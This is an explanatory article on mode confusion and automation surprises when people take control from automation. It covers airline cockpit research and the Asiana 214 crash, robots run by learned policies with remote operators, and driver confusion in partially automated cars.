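# Mode confusion and automation surprises when humans take control from automation

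## What a person must know when taking control

Mode confusion is a false belief about which state an automated machine is in, or about what it does in that state. An automation surprise occurs when the person in charge notices that the automation is not behaving as expected. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined both since the 1980s, mostly in airliner cockpits. The problems also arise elsewhere when a person takes control of a machine from automation, which is called a takeover. Drivers take over cars with automated steering, and remote helpers now take over robots.

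For example, a robot arm might pick up a cup, carry it towards a shelf and stop with the cup a few centimetres above the surface. A remote operator gets an alert, sees the scene through the robot's cameras and takes over. The video shows where the cup is, but the operator also needs to know several things it doesn't show.

The operator needs to know which parts of the machine they control, since they may control the arm while software still runs the gripper. They also need to know what task the automation was doing. An arm that stops above a shelf may have been setting a cup down there or carrying it past the shelf to the sink, and halfway through the two can look the same. The operator needs to know what the automation has already commanded, too. If the software sent an "open" command to the gripper just before the stop, and the gripper has yet to respond, an operator who lifts the arm will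 drop the cup, even if they understood the task. Finally, the operator needs to know what the automation will do next. It may stay passive until the operator releases it, or resume after a few seconds without input. At the hand-back, when control returns to the automation, it may also start the whole placement again.

An operator can be right about one of these things and wrong about another, and correcting one error may not correct the others. For example, a light marked "manual" gives the operator some information about who has control, but it doesn't show whether a command is already on its way to the gripper.

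### Modes, mental models and surprises

Human factors researchers call this operator's job supervisory control. The operator sets goals for the automation, monitors it and intervenes, but does not steer for most of the day.

A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it behaves and how it responds to inputs. For example, a driver who believes the car is in drive presses the accelerator to leave a parking space, and the car rolls backwards because it is in reverse. This is a mode error, an action that would suit one mode but is taken while the machine is in another. *Errors in Human Performance* (Norman, 1980), a report for the US Navy's research office, lists mode errors and describes observations of people using an office photocopier. They checked the machine's settings mainly when they wanted something unusual. Otherwise they assumed it was on the default settings, often wrongly.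 If operators of other machines behave the same way, they will check the mode least when they expect nothing unusual.

Mode confusion is the belief behind a mode error, but a person can be confused without making the error, as when a confused driver never touches the accelerator. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, pointed out that simple devices do nothing until the user acts, so a confused user has to act before anything goes wrong. But an autopilot can fly a long sequence of manoeuvres by itself, so the person's error may be a failure to step in.

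Mode awareness, the opposite of mode confusion, means knowing the automation's current mode and how it will behave and change from there. Knowing the current mode is not enough, because a pilot can read its name correctly and still not expect what the aircraft does a minute later. To anticipate this, a person needs a mental model, a working idea of how the automation behaves.

In Norman's account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators had a reasonable but false mental model. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. Thirteen seconds into the incident, the control system commanded the valve to close. The valve stuck open, but the control room indicator showed it closed because the indicator tracked the command, not the valve's position. A high temperature reading further along the pipe might have revealed the fault,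 but the operators already knew of a slight leak there and attributed the reading to it. The drain tank pressure gauge, which would most likely have changed their minds, was behind a panel seven feet high. The operators mistook the automation's command for the valve's actual state, and an operator who sees "gripper: open" on a screen can make the same mistake.

Pilots have their own short version of what they need to know. The human factors researcher Earl Wiener spent three years studying crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then an advanced and highly automated aircraft. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, found them enthusiastic in general, with mixed feelings about the effect of automation on workload and errors. Sarter and Woods credit Wiener with the three questions that pilots most often ask on such a flight deck,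 and they added the last one here:

- What is it doing?
- Why is it doing that?
- What will it do next?
- How in the world did we get into that mode?

The added question is about the past. A pilot who cannot answer it may leave the unwanted mode and then trigger it again with the same input. The list fits the cup fairly well, but it has no separate question about who controls which part of the machine or about commands that have been sent but have not yet arrived. A pilot might count both under "what is it doing".

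Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, traced automation surprises to the crew's earlier misunderstanding of what the automation was set up to do, was doing and would do. The misunderstanding may start with a mode error, or with a mode change that the automation made by itself. Crews generally discovered it from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their displays, for example when the aircraft flew through the altitude where it should have levelled off or passed the point where it should have begun to descend. By then there may be little time left to recover. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when three conditions occur together: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and the machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do.

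Automation surprises are common and mostly harmless. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) surveyed 200 airline pilots and estimated that each had about three a year. Nine in ten of the reported cases led to no undesired aircraft state, and one case led to damage. The pilots noticed the problem themselves in 89% of cases, and an alerting system caught it in 7%. The survey could only count misunderstandings that came to light, so pilots must have more false beliefs about the automation than it recorded.

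### Surprise, startle and slowness

Surprise at the automation is easy to confuse with slowness. An operator who knows what a robot arm was doing but needs four seconds to reach the controls is slow but not mistaken. Another operator may take the controls in half a second and move a cup the wrong way. The second operator would score better in a study that records only reaction times.

Startle is the bodily and emotional reaction to something abrupt and threatening, with a flinch and a racing heart followed by stress. Surprise is a reaction to an event that a person did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the two. In a moving simulator, 26 professional pilots each flew eight scenarios. One included a lightning strike on a night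 when the weather report had mentioned thunderstorms, which should startle pilots without surprising them much. In another, the main flight display went black without a bang or immediate danger, which should surprise them without startling them much. Throughout, the pilots listened to spoken digits and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones.

The more startled the pilots reported being, the more slowly they answered, but the researchers found no significant link between surprise and speed. This does not mean automation surprises are harmless, because the pilots faced events such as an engine failure or shifting cargo, none of which involved an autopilot mode change. The main danger in an automation surprise is also that the person acts on a false belief, which can happen even when their thinking has not slowed.

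### From text editors to cockpits

The study of modes began with office software. Larry Tesler, a programmer at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and later at Apple, found in the 1960s that he kept making mistakes because of the modes in interactive programs. Tesler's *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste* describes editors in which a letter key typed that letter in one mode and gave a command in another. In a well-known story about Bravo, an editor from the Xerox centre, a user typed "edit" without noticing that the program was in command mode. The "e" selected the entire document, the "d" deleted it, the "i" began an insertion, and the "t" became the new text.

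Tesler's remedy was to get rid of modes. In 1975 he and a colleague, Tim Mott, finished Gypsy, an editor that kept Bravo's code but replaced its interface with a nearly modeless one. Even Tesler accepted modes in drawing programs, provided that the program shows the current mode where the user is almost certain to be looking. O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* attributes a milder lesson to Norman, who inferred in 1983 that mode errors suggest the need for better feedback.

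In a chemical plant or an aircraft, the mode determines both what operator input means and what the machine does when nobody touches it. Tesler's 1981 definition of a mode as a state with "no role other than to place an interpretation on operator input" fits a text editor, which does nothing until somebody types, but is too narrow for these systems.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines how automation affects the people who monitor it, mainly in industrial plants. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that were too hard to automate. The two main tasks left are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

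Bainbridge argues that manual skill fades without practice. An operator who has only watched a process for months may set it swinging around its target after taking over, and then be unable to tell whether the fault or their own clumsy corrections are causing the swings. Knowledge of how the plant works fades too, since people recall best what they use often. The operator also needs to know the present situation. Someone who has been controlling a process remembers the results of earlier predictions and decisions about it rather than the raw readings, and this knowledge takes time to build up. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over at once has to act on minimal information.

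People also struggle to monitor automation. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The automation may hide a growing fault by correcting for it, until the fault is too large to correct. Nor can a person check a computer's decisions in real time when it decides faster and weighs more factors than they can. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point about skill, noting that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

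Her paper draws on earlier studies and industrial experience and reports no new experiment. She advised letting the machine shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap. The hard cases are systems that somebody has to stabilise, such as an aircraft in flight.

The airliners that Sarter and Woods studied gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude. A mode could change because a pilot had pressed something, because the aircraft had reached a programmed altitude, or because the system was keeping the aircraft out of an unsafe condition. From pilots' reports, observation of training and a simulator experiment, Sarter and Woods concluded that lapses in mode awareness came mainly from faulty mental models and from displays that made the automation's activity hard to follow, and they blamed designers for both.

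A rival explanation is complacency, meaning that people trust reliable automation too much and stop checking it. *Models of Automation Surprise* compared the two explanations and favored missing knowledge, but its evidence does not fully support that conclusion. When asked what had caused their latest surprise, 63% of the pilots surveyed named a system malfunction, 19% a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems, and 12% too much trust. The study also counts the malfunction answers as a lack of understanding, on the grounds that aircraft systems rarely fail. That may well be right, but those pilots did not report a lack of understanding. Complacency may also be underreported, because complacent pilots may not recognize it in themselves.

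### Robots without a list of modes

An autopilot has a list of modes that a pilot can, in principle, learn. Similarly, a conventionally programmed robot arm follows steps that someone wrote down (approach the shelf, lower the cup, open the gripper, withdraw), and a screen can show which step is running.

Many newer robots instead run on a learned policy, a neural network trained to turn observations, and often an instruction, into robot actions. For the cup, the observations would be the latest camera images and the current positions of the joints and gripper, and the instruction might be "put the cup on the shelf". The network outputs numbers that specify where each joint should be a fraction of a second later and how wide the gripper should open. Motor controllers move the arm towards those targets, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats. The training data often come from people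 who steered the robot through the task many times, and training adjusts the network until its outputs resemble what those people did.

The policy often outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot then executes. If a chunk holds 50 actions and the robot executes 25 per second, one pass through the network produces two seconds of motion. If the operator takes over after half a second, 1.5 seconds of commands remain, and the software around the policy determines whether the robot discards or executes them.

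The software around the policy has modes, such as "policy running", "operator in control" and "stopped", and an operator can confuse them just as a pilot can. But the policy itself need not contain a state labelled "lowering the cup", so a display may not be able to show the operator what the arm's movement was for. The operator then has to guess from the movement, and some policies can move the arm differently in the same scene on different runs.

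Companies already sell robots that depend on remote human help. In February 2026, Weave Robotics was shipping Isaac 0, a laundry-folding robot that costs about $8,000, to customers in the San Francisco Bay Area. It folds common garments in 30 to 90 minutes. *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* (Jungco, 2026) reports that remote specialists correct its mistakes in real time when it gets stuck. According to RobotDyn's *Weave Robotics’ Isaac 0*, each intervention lasts 5 to 10 seconds, and the specialist works from the robot's camera feeds. Noqta reports that a remote operator can also step in when the robot's successor, Isaac 1, can't do a task itself. A reviewer at New Atlas complained that much of the marketing for Isaac 0 reads as if the robot were fully autonomous. Customers who believe this may not realise that a person sometimes moves the robot's arms.

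Isaac 0 also receives weekly AI updates, which may make it fold better. But a specialist who has learned how the robot tends to fail may find some of that knowledge out of date a week later, a problem airline pilots seldom face.

Ten seconds is much shorter than the quarter of an hour that Bainbridge's plant operators allowed themselves. It may be enough for laundry, because a half-folded shirt stays where it is while the specialist looks at it, and a bad fold does little harm. Laundry fits Bainbridge's case of a process that can be shut down with little loss. The arm above the shelf can wait in the same way only while its gripper keeps hold of the cup, and a robot balancing on two legs cannot switch off its motors while somebody works out what it was doing.

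## How pilots lose track of what the automation is doing

Airline pilots have an advantage over the operator of a learned robot because their displays show which modes the automation is in, but the pilots still lose track of those modes.

On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the control surfaces, and a separate autothrottle moves the levers that set engine power. Pilots give both systems targets, such as an altitude of 10,000 feet or a speed of 180 knots, on a panel below the windscreen. They can also program a whole route into the flight management system, a computer that then supplies the targets. A strip at the top of each pilot's main display shows the current modes as abbreviations. According to Boeing researchers cited in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), a typical airliner had about 25 modes for thrust, turning and vertical flight by 2004.

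Pilots could probably cope with 25 modes if the modes changed only when someone deliberately changed them.

### Modes that change by themselves

In December 2007, the captain of a Boeing 737 set the autopilot to turn to a heading of 325 degrees. Partway through the turn, the aircraft hit the turbulent wake of another aircraft, and the automation switched to a mode that no longer followed the selected heading. Neither pilot noticed. The aircraft kept turning and was about 70 degrees off when an air traffic controller gave them a corrective heading.

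Inattention by the crew may not be enough to explain this. In a 1995 simulator experiment, which Rosenkrans also describes, researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path, although the display showed every change in the normal way.

Pilots also arm modes, which means selecting them now to engage later, when the aircraft meets some condition. Before landing, for example, a pilot may arm a mode that follows a radio beam to the runway. The aircraft keeps its old heading until it reaches the beam, perhaps 40 seconds later, and then turns by itself. By then the pilot may be thinking about something else. The pilot may also forget a setting the mode depends on. In the simulator experiment by Sarter and Woods, eight of 20 pilots engaged the mode for a landing approach without first selecting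 a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not begin to descend.

In an automatic reversion, the automation switches from the mode the pilot chose to another. If a pilot sets too steep a climb in a 737, the aircraft starts to lose speed, so the automation stops holding the climb rate and switches to a mode that keeps the speed safe. Eleven of the 20 pilots could not say that this would happen. A reversion can also remove a protection. In 1979 a DC-10 stalled over Luxembourg, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought the captain might have pulled a speed knob while setting it. That would have switched the autopilot from holding the airspeed to holding the rate of climb. At high altitude the engines could not sustain that climb, so the autopilot kept raising the nose.

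The effect of a pilot's input can depend on what the automation is doing at that moment. Sarter and Woods give the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore as an example. The aircraft had a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle, the autopilot lowers the nose to maintain speed, and the automation ignores any altitude limits in the programmed route. A pilot could select this mode by pulling the altitude knob, but it also engaged if a pilot dialled in a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did this without realising how close the aircraft was, and so had no reason to expect a mode change or look for one. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

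Two pilots share the same automation, so either can change a mode without the other knowing. In February 2007, a first officer on a DC-9 at about 34,000 feet was cleaning the throttles and autopilot panel with a wet wipe and accidentally set the autopilot to climb. Light turbulence hid the slow climb from both pilots until an altitude alarm sounded after the aircraft had gained 250 feet. That same month, a first officer on a Boeing 757 selected a descent to 6,100 feet while the captain was checking the programmed route. The selected mode did not account for a 10,000-foot minimum at a point ahead, and the aircraft was already at about 9,400 feet when the captain told the first officer to pull up. Sarter and Woods thought such problems were most obvious when two experienced operators had developed different ways of using the system.

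### Displays that work best for pilots who expect the change

Pilots could in principle catch most of these changes by reading the mode display. Boeing's displays draw a green box around each new mode for a few seconds to attract attention, but Boeing's research found that pilots miss 30 to 40% of the changes. Little happens for long stretches of a flight, so pilots do not watch the mode display continuously. Like Norman's photocopier users, they tend not to check the mode when they expect nothing unusual.

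Some displays are also ambiguous. Sarter and Woods describe an aircraft in which pilots use the same display to enter either a descent rate or a descent angle. A rate of 2,500 feet per minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees look almost alike, so the pilot must check a separate label to know which one the aircraft will follow. Confusion between vertical modes also contributed to the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 in France. Investigators attributed the abnormally fast descent to a command the crew gave by accident because they thought they had selected a different mode.

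Other displays signal a problem by removing something. In their simulator, Sarter and Woods switched off the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. This made two symbols disappear from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods designed this experiment to find out what pilots believed about the automation. Each pilot flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a Boeing 737-300 trainer, while an instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control. Fourteen of the 20 pilots had flown the aircraft in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in such automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. The researchers tested the pilots during the flight with questions, changed instructions and faults.

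Just before takeoff, each pilot was asked how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. At the start of the takeoff run, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers to takeoff power. Below 64 knots, it pushes them forward again if the pilot pulls them back, and above 64 knots it leaves them where the pilot puts them. At 40 knots the pilot therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle, or the engines may return to takeoff power while the pilot is trying to stop.

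Sixteen of the 20 pilots described pulling the throttles back, using reverse thrust and braking by hand, which would leave the autothrottle connected. When the researchers asked specifically about the autothrottle, three realised they had missed a step. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back, just in case. The other four pilots gave the right answer at once, but one of them thought disconnecting the autothrottle was just standard procedure and did not know what it prevented.

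Most of the 16 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle worked during takeoff. Three could explain it but had not used that knowledge when they described how to stop the takeoff. Knowledge that a person can recite but does not apply when it is needed is called inert knowledge. More classroom teaching of the same facts would probably not have helped those three, and Sarter and Woods recommended practice in realistic situations.

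The result is limited because the pilots described the procedure rather than carrying it out. Some argued afterwards that in a real cockpit they might feel the levers push against their hand and hold the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not understand the autothrottle would realize in time that they needed to do this.

Later in the flight, when the aircraft was in approach mode and following the radio beams towards the runway, the researchers asked the pilots how they would leave that mode if air traffic control ordered a turn and a new altitude to avoid another aircraft. A pilot could press the go-around buttons on the throttles, switch off the autopilot and both flight directors (the systems that draw steering guidance on the pilots' displays), or retune a navigation radio. Three pilots knew all of these methods, three knew two, and seven knew none. The other seven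 suggested at least one method that works and at least one that does not, most often pressing the approach button again. With another aircraft close by, a pilot might not have time to discover that the first method had failed.

The pilots were also poor at predicting what the mode display would show. Only five expected both main labels that appear during takeoff, and three could not name either. Only five knew the altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available during a landing. Pilots need these predictions to look at the display at the right moment.

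Experience made a large difference on only three of the tasks. One was the question about climbing too steeply, which all six trainees got wrong, compared with five of the 14 experienced pilots. Five of the six trainees also forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggested that pilots who forget are treating the automation like a human colleague, who would understand that a new altitude is an altitude to fly to. Experienced pilots also adapted their choice of mode to the situation, and near the ground they preferred simpler modes that needed less typing.

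A pilot may fly a thousand hours of ordinary flights without once abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots. Pilots can also get by for years on a few familiar modes without discovering what they have misunderstood about the others. "I never knew that I did not know this," one pilot told researchers. Researchers have since developed ways to search for such gaps by formally comparing the machine with the operator's model of it.

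The sample was small, and the researchers chose situations they suspected would cause trouble. So the experiment shows that experienced pilots can have serious gaps in their understanding, but not how often those gaps matter on ordinary flights.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The aviation writer James Albright reproduces much of the NTSB's accident report, including a timeline accurate to fractions of a second.

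The pilot flying was an experienced captain who had recently moved to the 777 from the Airbus A320. The captain beside him was on his first flight as an instructor, and a first officer sat behind them as an observer. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. The pilot flying had never flown a visual approach in a 777 without it, except in a simulator.

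Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was about 400 feet too high. To descend faster, the pilot selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. He had recently set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing and climb, and had apparently forgotten. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the automation began a climb and the thrust levers moved forward.

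About three seconds later he disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Because he had overridden the autothrottle by hand, it switched to a mode called HOLD, which cuts power to the motors that move the levers, so they stay where the pilot leaves them. "HOLD" appeared on the display in a green box for ten seconds, but according to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, none of the three pilots noticed.

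HOLD is usually harmless because, in a normal flight level change descent, the autopilot controls the speed by raising or lowering the nose while the engines idle. The autothrottle had been in HOLD during such a descent a few minutes earlier, and had gone back to controlling speed when the pilot selected another mode. This time he had disconnected the autopilot, so the automation was not controlling the speed at all.

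He told investigators he believed that the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed while it was switched on, and that if a pilot moved the levers by hand, it would resume control once the pilot let go. He also expected it to add power if the aircraft became too slow, as a protection on the A320 did. The 777 has a similar feature, which pilots call "wake-up", but it does not work in HOLD. Cox (2014), one of the NTSB's investigators, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing introduced HOLD to give pilots more flexibility. In older aircraft, they had to disconnect the autothrottle to adjust the thrust briefly.

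So the pilot had taken control of the thrust without knowing it. He thought the automation was still doing more than it was. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, by contrast, the crews were flying by hand and had to counteract software that kept pushing the nose down.

The crew nearly corrected the mistake by accident. Seven seconds after HOLD appeared, the pilot asked the instructor to turn off the flight director. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off on a visual approach and then turning the second pilot's back on. With the autopilot disconnected, having both off at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, which would have held the 137 knots the pilot had selected by then. Both captains recalled the instructor doing this, but the recorded data show that he turned off only the pilot's flight director.

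The thrust levers stayed at idle for more than a minute. Nobody added power until 28 seconds after the speed dropped below 137 knots. At about 200 feet the instructor saw that the speed was 120 knots and thought the autothrottle might not be working. An alarm sounded 11 seconds before impact. The NTSB's tests indicated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the ground if the crew had begun to climb then, but the instructor pushed the levers forward about four seconds later.

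Other pilots at the airline misunderstood the autothrottle too. Investigators asked an Asiana 777 instructor what would happen if a pilot pulled the levers back in the same situation, and he answered that they would move forward again after the pilot let go. Two other instructors correctly answered that the autothrottle would go into HOLD and stay there until the pilot chose another mode. A contractor who had taught Asiana's pilots in the simulator since 2006 did not learn until 2012 that HOLD removed the low-speed protection.

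But one ground instructor did know, because he had run into the problem himself on several approaches. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that he had warned a class that included the accident pilot. Two classmates remembered the warning, according to UPI's *NTSB* (2013). The interviews don't show whether the pilot forgot it or remembered it as a fact about the autothrottle without connecting it to what he was doing. Either way, one classroom warning was not enough, and the airline never added it to its manuals.

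Asiana criticised the design of the autothrottle and argued that the low-speed alarm came too late, while Boeing pointed to "numerous cues" that the crew could see and feel (AIN, 2014). The NTSB found that the probable cause was crew error, including the pilot's unintended deactivation of the automatic speed control and the crew's failure to monitor airspeed. It also found that the automation's complexity and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training contributed to the crash. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the US aviation regulator to review how the 777 controls airspeed, so that manufacturers could make such systems more intuitive.

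Boeing's point about the cues has some merit. The pilots did not need to understand HOLD to see that they were too slow, because their displays showed the airspeed. William Bramble, another NTSB investigator, explained in Rosenkrans's account that they did not look sooner because they were busy and tired, and because they thought the autothrottle was controlling the speed and so turned their attention to other things. The pilot's false belief therefore also gave him a reason not to check the airspeed, which would have corrected it.

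### Complacency or sensemaking

Researchers have two main explanations for surprises like this. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute them to complacency, which they expect to grow as long as the operator has no reason to doubt the automation. Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field focus on sensemaking, the way people fit what they observe into their current understanding of a situation. In their account, a pilot explains away small discrepancies until one is too large to explain, and then has to work out what is happening.

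The explanations suggest different remedies. If complacency is the main problem, airlines should find ways to keep pilots checking the automation. If sensemaking is the main problem, airlines should give pilots practice with confusing situations, and manufacturers should make the automation easier to understand.

Robert de Boer and Sidney Dekker tried to decide between them in *Models of Automation Surprise*, using a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots described in *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017). De Boer and his colleagues recruited pilots through the Dutch pilots' union, pilots' websites and preflight briefings, and asked them to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" The median pilot made 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is very roughly one per hundred flights, at least among the pilots who volunteered to answer. De Boer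 and Hurts estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years.

Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and on duty periods longer than eight hours. Poor understanding of the automation could explain the first two patterns. It explains the effect of long duty periods less well, since pilots do not know less about the autopilot after eight hours than after two. They may instead be less attentive or slower to use what they know.

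De Boer and Dekker compared the explanations on three points, one of which was trust. They reasoned that if complacency were the cause, a surprise should sharply reduce a pilot's trust in the automation. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said their trust had not changed, and only 9% reported a drop in the upper half of the scale. De Boer and Dekker counted this in favour of sensemaking. But some of those pilots had caused the surprise by entering something wrong, so they had no reason to trust the automation less. De Boer and Dekker also acknowledge that earlier studies found no strong link between how much people say they trust automation and how closely they monitor it.

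They also expected a complacent pilot to need an alarm or a colleague to point out the problem, but 89% of the pilots had noticed it themselves. This is weaker evidence against complacency than it seems, because a complacent pilot can also notice when the aircraft flies through its target altitude. The survey also could not count the misunderstandings that pilots never discovered, which is where complacency would have the most effect.

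*Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) examined 234 surprises that airline crews reported to a national safety database in the United States in 2012. Pilots were the first to notice in 78% of cases, but air traffic controllers noticed before them or at the same time in 20%. When the aircraft had strayed sideways from its course, controllers noticed first in 63% of cases. In the Dutch survey, controllers discovered none of the surprises. Pilots may be especially likely to file a report after a controller has caught them off course, so the American figures could exaggerate the controllers' role. Even so, the reports show that a crew can miss a problem that somebody outside the aircraft can see.

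De Boer and Dekker's last comparison covered what the pilots thought had caused the surprise. The pilots reported malfunctions in 63% of events, and De Boer and Dekker treated these reports as cases of poor understanding. Trippe and Mauro's analysis partly supports this interpretation. Among the surprises whose trigger they could identify, pilots' actions set off 66% and technical systems 24%. Real faults therefore seem rarer than the Dutch pilots thought, but too common to ignore. In many of the American cases, nobody could confirm the fault either, because the pilots seldom reported what the mechanics found.

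The paper's figures of 12% for too much trust and 63% for malfunctions can't be compared directly. Pilots could choose several causes, and the 12% is a share of all 315 causes they chose, while the 63% is a share of the 180 events. As a share of events, the figure for too much trust is 21%. The paper doesn't state which total it used for its 19% for lack of knowledge. If that is also a share of events, more pilots blamed too much trust than blamed lack of knowledge. When the researchers asked about surprises in general, lack of knowledge scored slightly higher than too much trust, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale.

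Trust and knowledge are also hard to separate as causes in a case like Asiana 214, where the pilots trusted the autothrottle because they misunderstood it. A survey that counts trust and knowledge as rival causes would have to list that crew under one or both.

Sarter and Woods's experiment is more direct evidence that knowledge matters, because it tested what pilots knew instead of asking them what had gone wrong. Trippe and Mauro's findings give a further reason to consider the pilots' circumstances. About half of the 140 surprises that pilots had set off began while they were trying to follow an air traffic control instruction, often close to landing, when they had to reprogram the automation and fly the approach at the same time.

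Surprised pilots do not always take over from the automation. In 45% of the American cases where the crew had been using automation, they switched to flying by hand. In the other 55%, they used automation to recover, sometimes in a simpler mode.

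## Drivers who misjudge which tasks the car is performing

The Asiana pilot took over the thrust without realising it. Car drivers, who have far less training, can make a similar mistake. Many new cars can steer and control their speed on a motorway, and a driver can take back one of these tasks while the car keeps doing the other.

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has set, slows down behind slower vehicles and speeds up again when the road ahead is clear. Lane centring steers the car. Somebody also has to watch the road for hazards and for mistakes by the automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls a car Level 2 if it steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away under certain conditions but must take over when the car requests it.

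### Taking over half the car

Suppose a car is following a lorry at 50 mph with its cruise control set to 70. The driver steers into the next lane to overtake, and in some cars this switches off lane centring. Cruise control stays on and, with no vehicle ahead, accelerates the car towards 70. That will surprise a driver who thought that turning the wheel had cancelled all the automation. A driver who thinks lane centring is still on may relax their grip in the new lane, leaving neither the driver nor the car steering. If the driver brakes instead, cruise control switches off, and in some cars lane centring does too.

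Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, asked 838 licensed drivers who would be steering and who would be controlling the speed after each kind of intervention in a Level 2 car. They also checked the owner's manuals of nine cars, each from a different brand.

| Driver's action | Respondents who thought the driver then steers | Cars that switch off steering assistance | Respondents who thought the driver then controls speed | Cars that switch off cruise control |
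|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 77% | 5 of 9 | 87% | 9 of 9 |
| Turning the wheel | 94% | 5 of 9 | 46% | 0 of 9 |
| Accelerating | 44% | 2 of 9, after a long press | 86% | 5 of 9, after a long press |

Most respondents knew that braking cancels cruise control. But nearly half thought that turning the wheel would give them control of the speed, which is not true of any of the nine cars. On average, fewer than 3% chose "I don't know", so most of those who were wrong did not realise they didn't know the answer.

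The 23% who thought the car would keep steering after they braked may be making the more dangerous mistake. In five of the nine cars, nobody would be steering if these drivers braked and then let go of the wheel. On a straight road, the car might still stay in its lane for a few seconds, so the driver would get no early sign of the error.

The survey probably overstates some of the confusion. Only 229 respondents had used both cruise control and steering assistance. The researchers also asked who was "mainly" performing each task. Some cars only nudge the wheel while the driver steers, so for those cars "the driver" is a reasonable answer even when the assistance is on.

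Owners of these systems also misunderstand them. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) surveyed 1,260 owners of Ford, Nissan, Tesla and General Motors cars with Level 2 automation. Most owners of each make thought that lane centring stayed on while they steered within the lane. At the time, this was true of the Ford and Nissan systems but not of the Tesla and General Motors systems. According to Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving*, steering switched Tesla's lane centring off, but only paused General Motors' until the driver stopped steering.

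These rules also affect how willing drivers are to step in. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to a system that switches off were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a further complication in Ford's system, BlueCruise. BlueCruise has one mode in which drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and another, for certain mapped motorways, in which they may let go. They must watch the road in both. If the driver presses the accelerator and goes past 80 mph in the hands-free mode, BlueCruise switches to the hands-on mode by itself, and the driver must hold the wheel again.

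### Cars that sometimes let the driver look away

Level 2 and Level 3 automation can feel the same to the driver because the car steers and controls its speed in both. The driver has to watch the road in Level 2 but not in Level 3, and can't tell from the car's movement which level is active.

Having both Level 2 and Level 3 in one car seems to make mode confusion worse. Feldhütter and colleagues found in 2018 that drivers who switched between the two made more mode errors than drivers who only had Level 2. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) describe that result and their own road study in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* Sixteen people drove a modified Volvo for about 45 minutes on a city highway in Gothenburg, Sweden. They could drive manually, use Level 2, or use Level 3 when the car offered it. A hidden driver in the back seat simulated Level 3. The researchers filmed the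 participants, asked them to think aloud and interviewed them afterwards.

Five of the 16 participants took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, despite being told to keep them on. Some may have thought they were in Level 3. Others may have misunderstood the instructions or been testing the car. In two of the 11 cases, the driver's hands hovered beside the wheel. Three participants kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3, and one of them was still trying to work out how the two systems differed.

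Three participants accidentally switched off Level 2 a total of six times by pressing a pedal. They noticed after a while but did not understand the cause. One said, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to."

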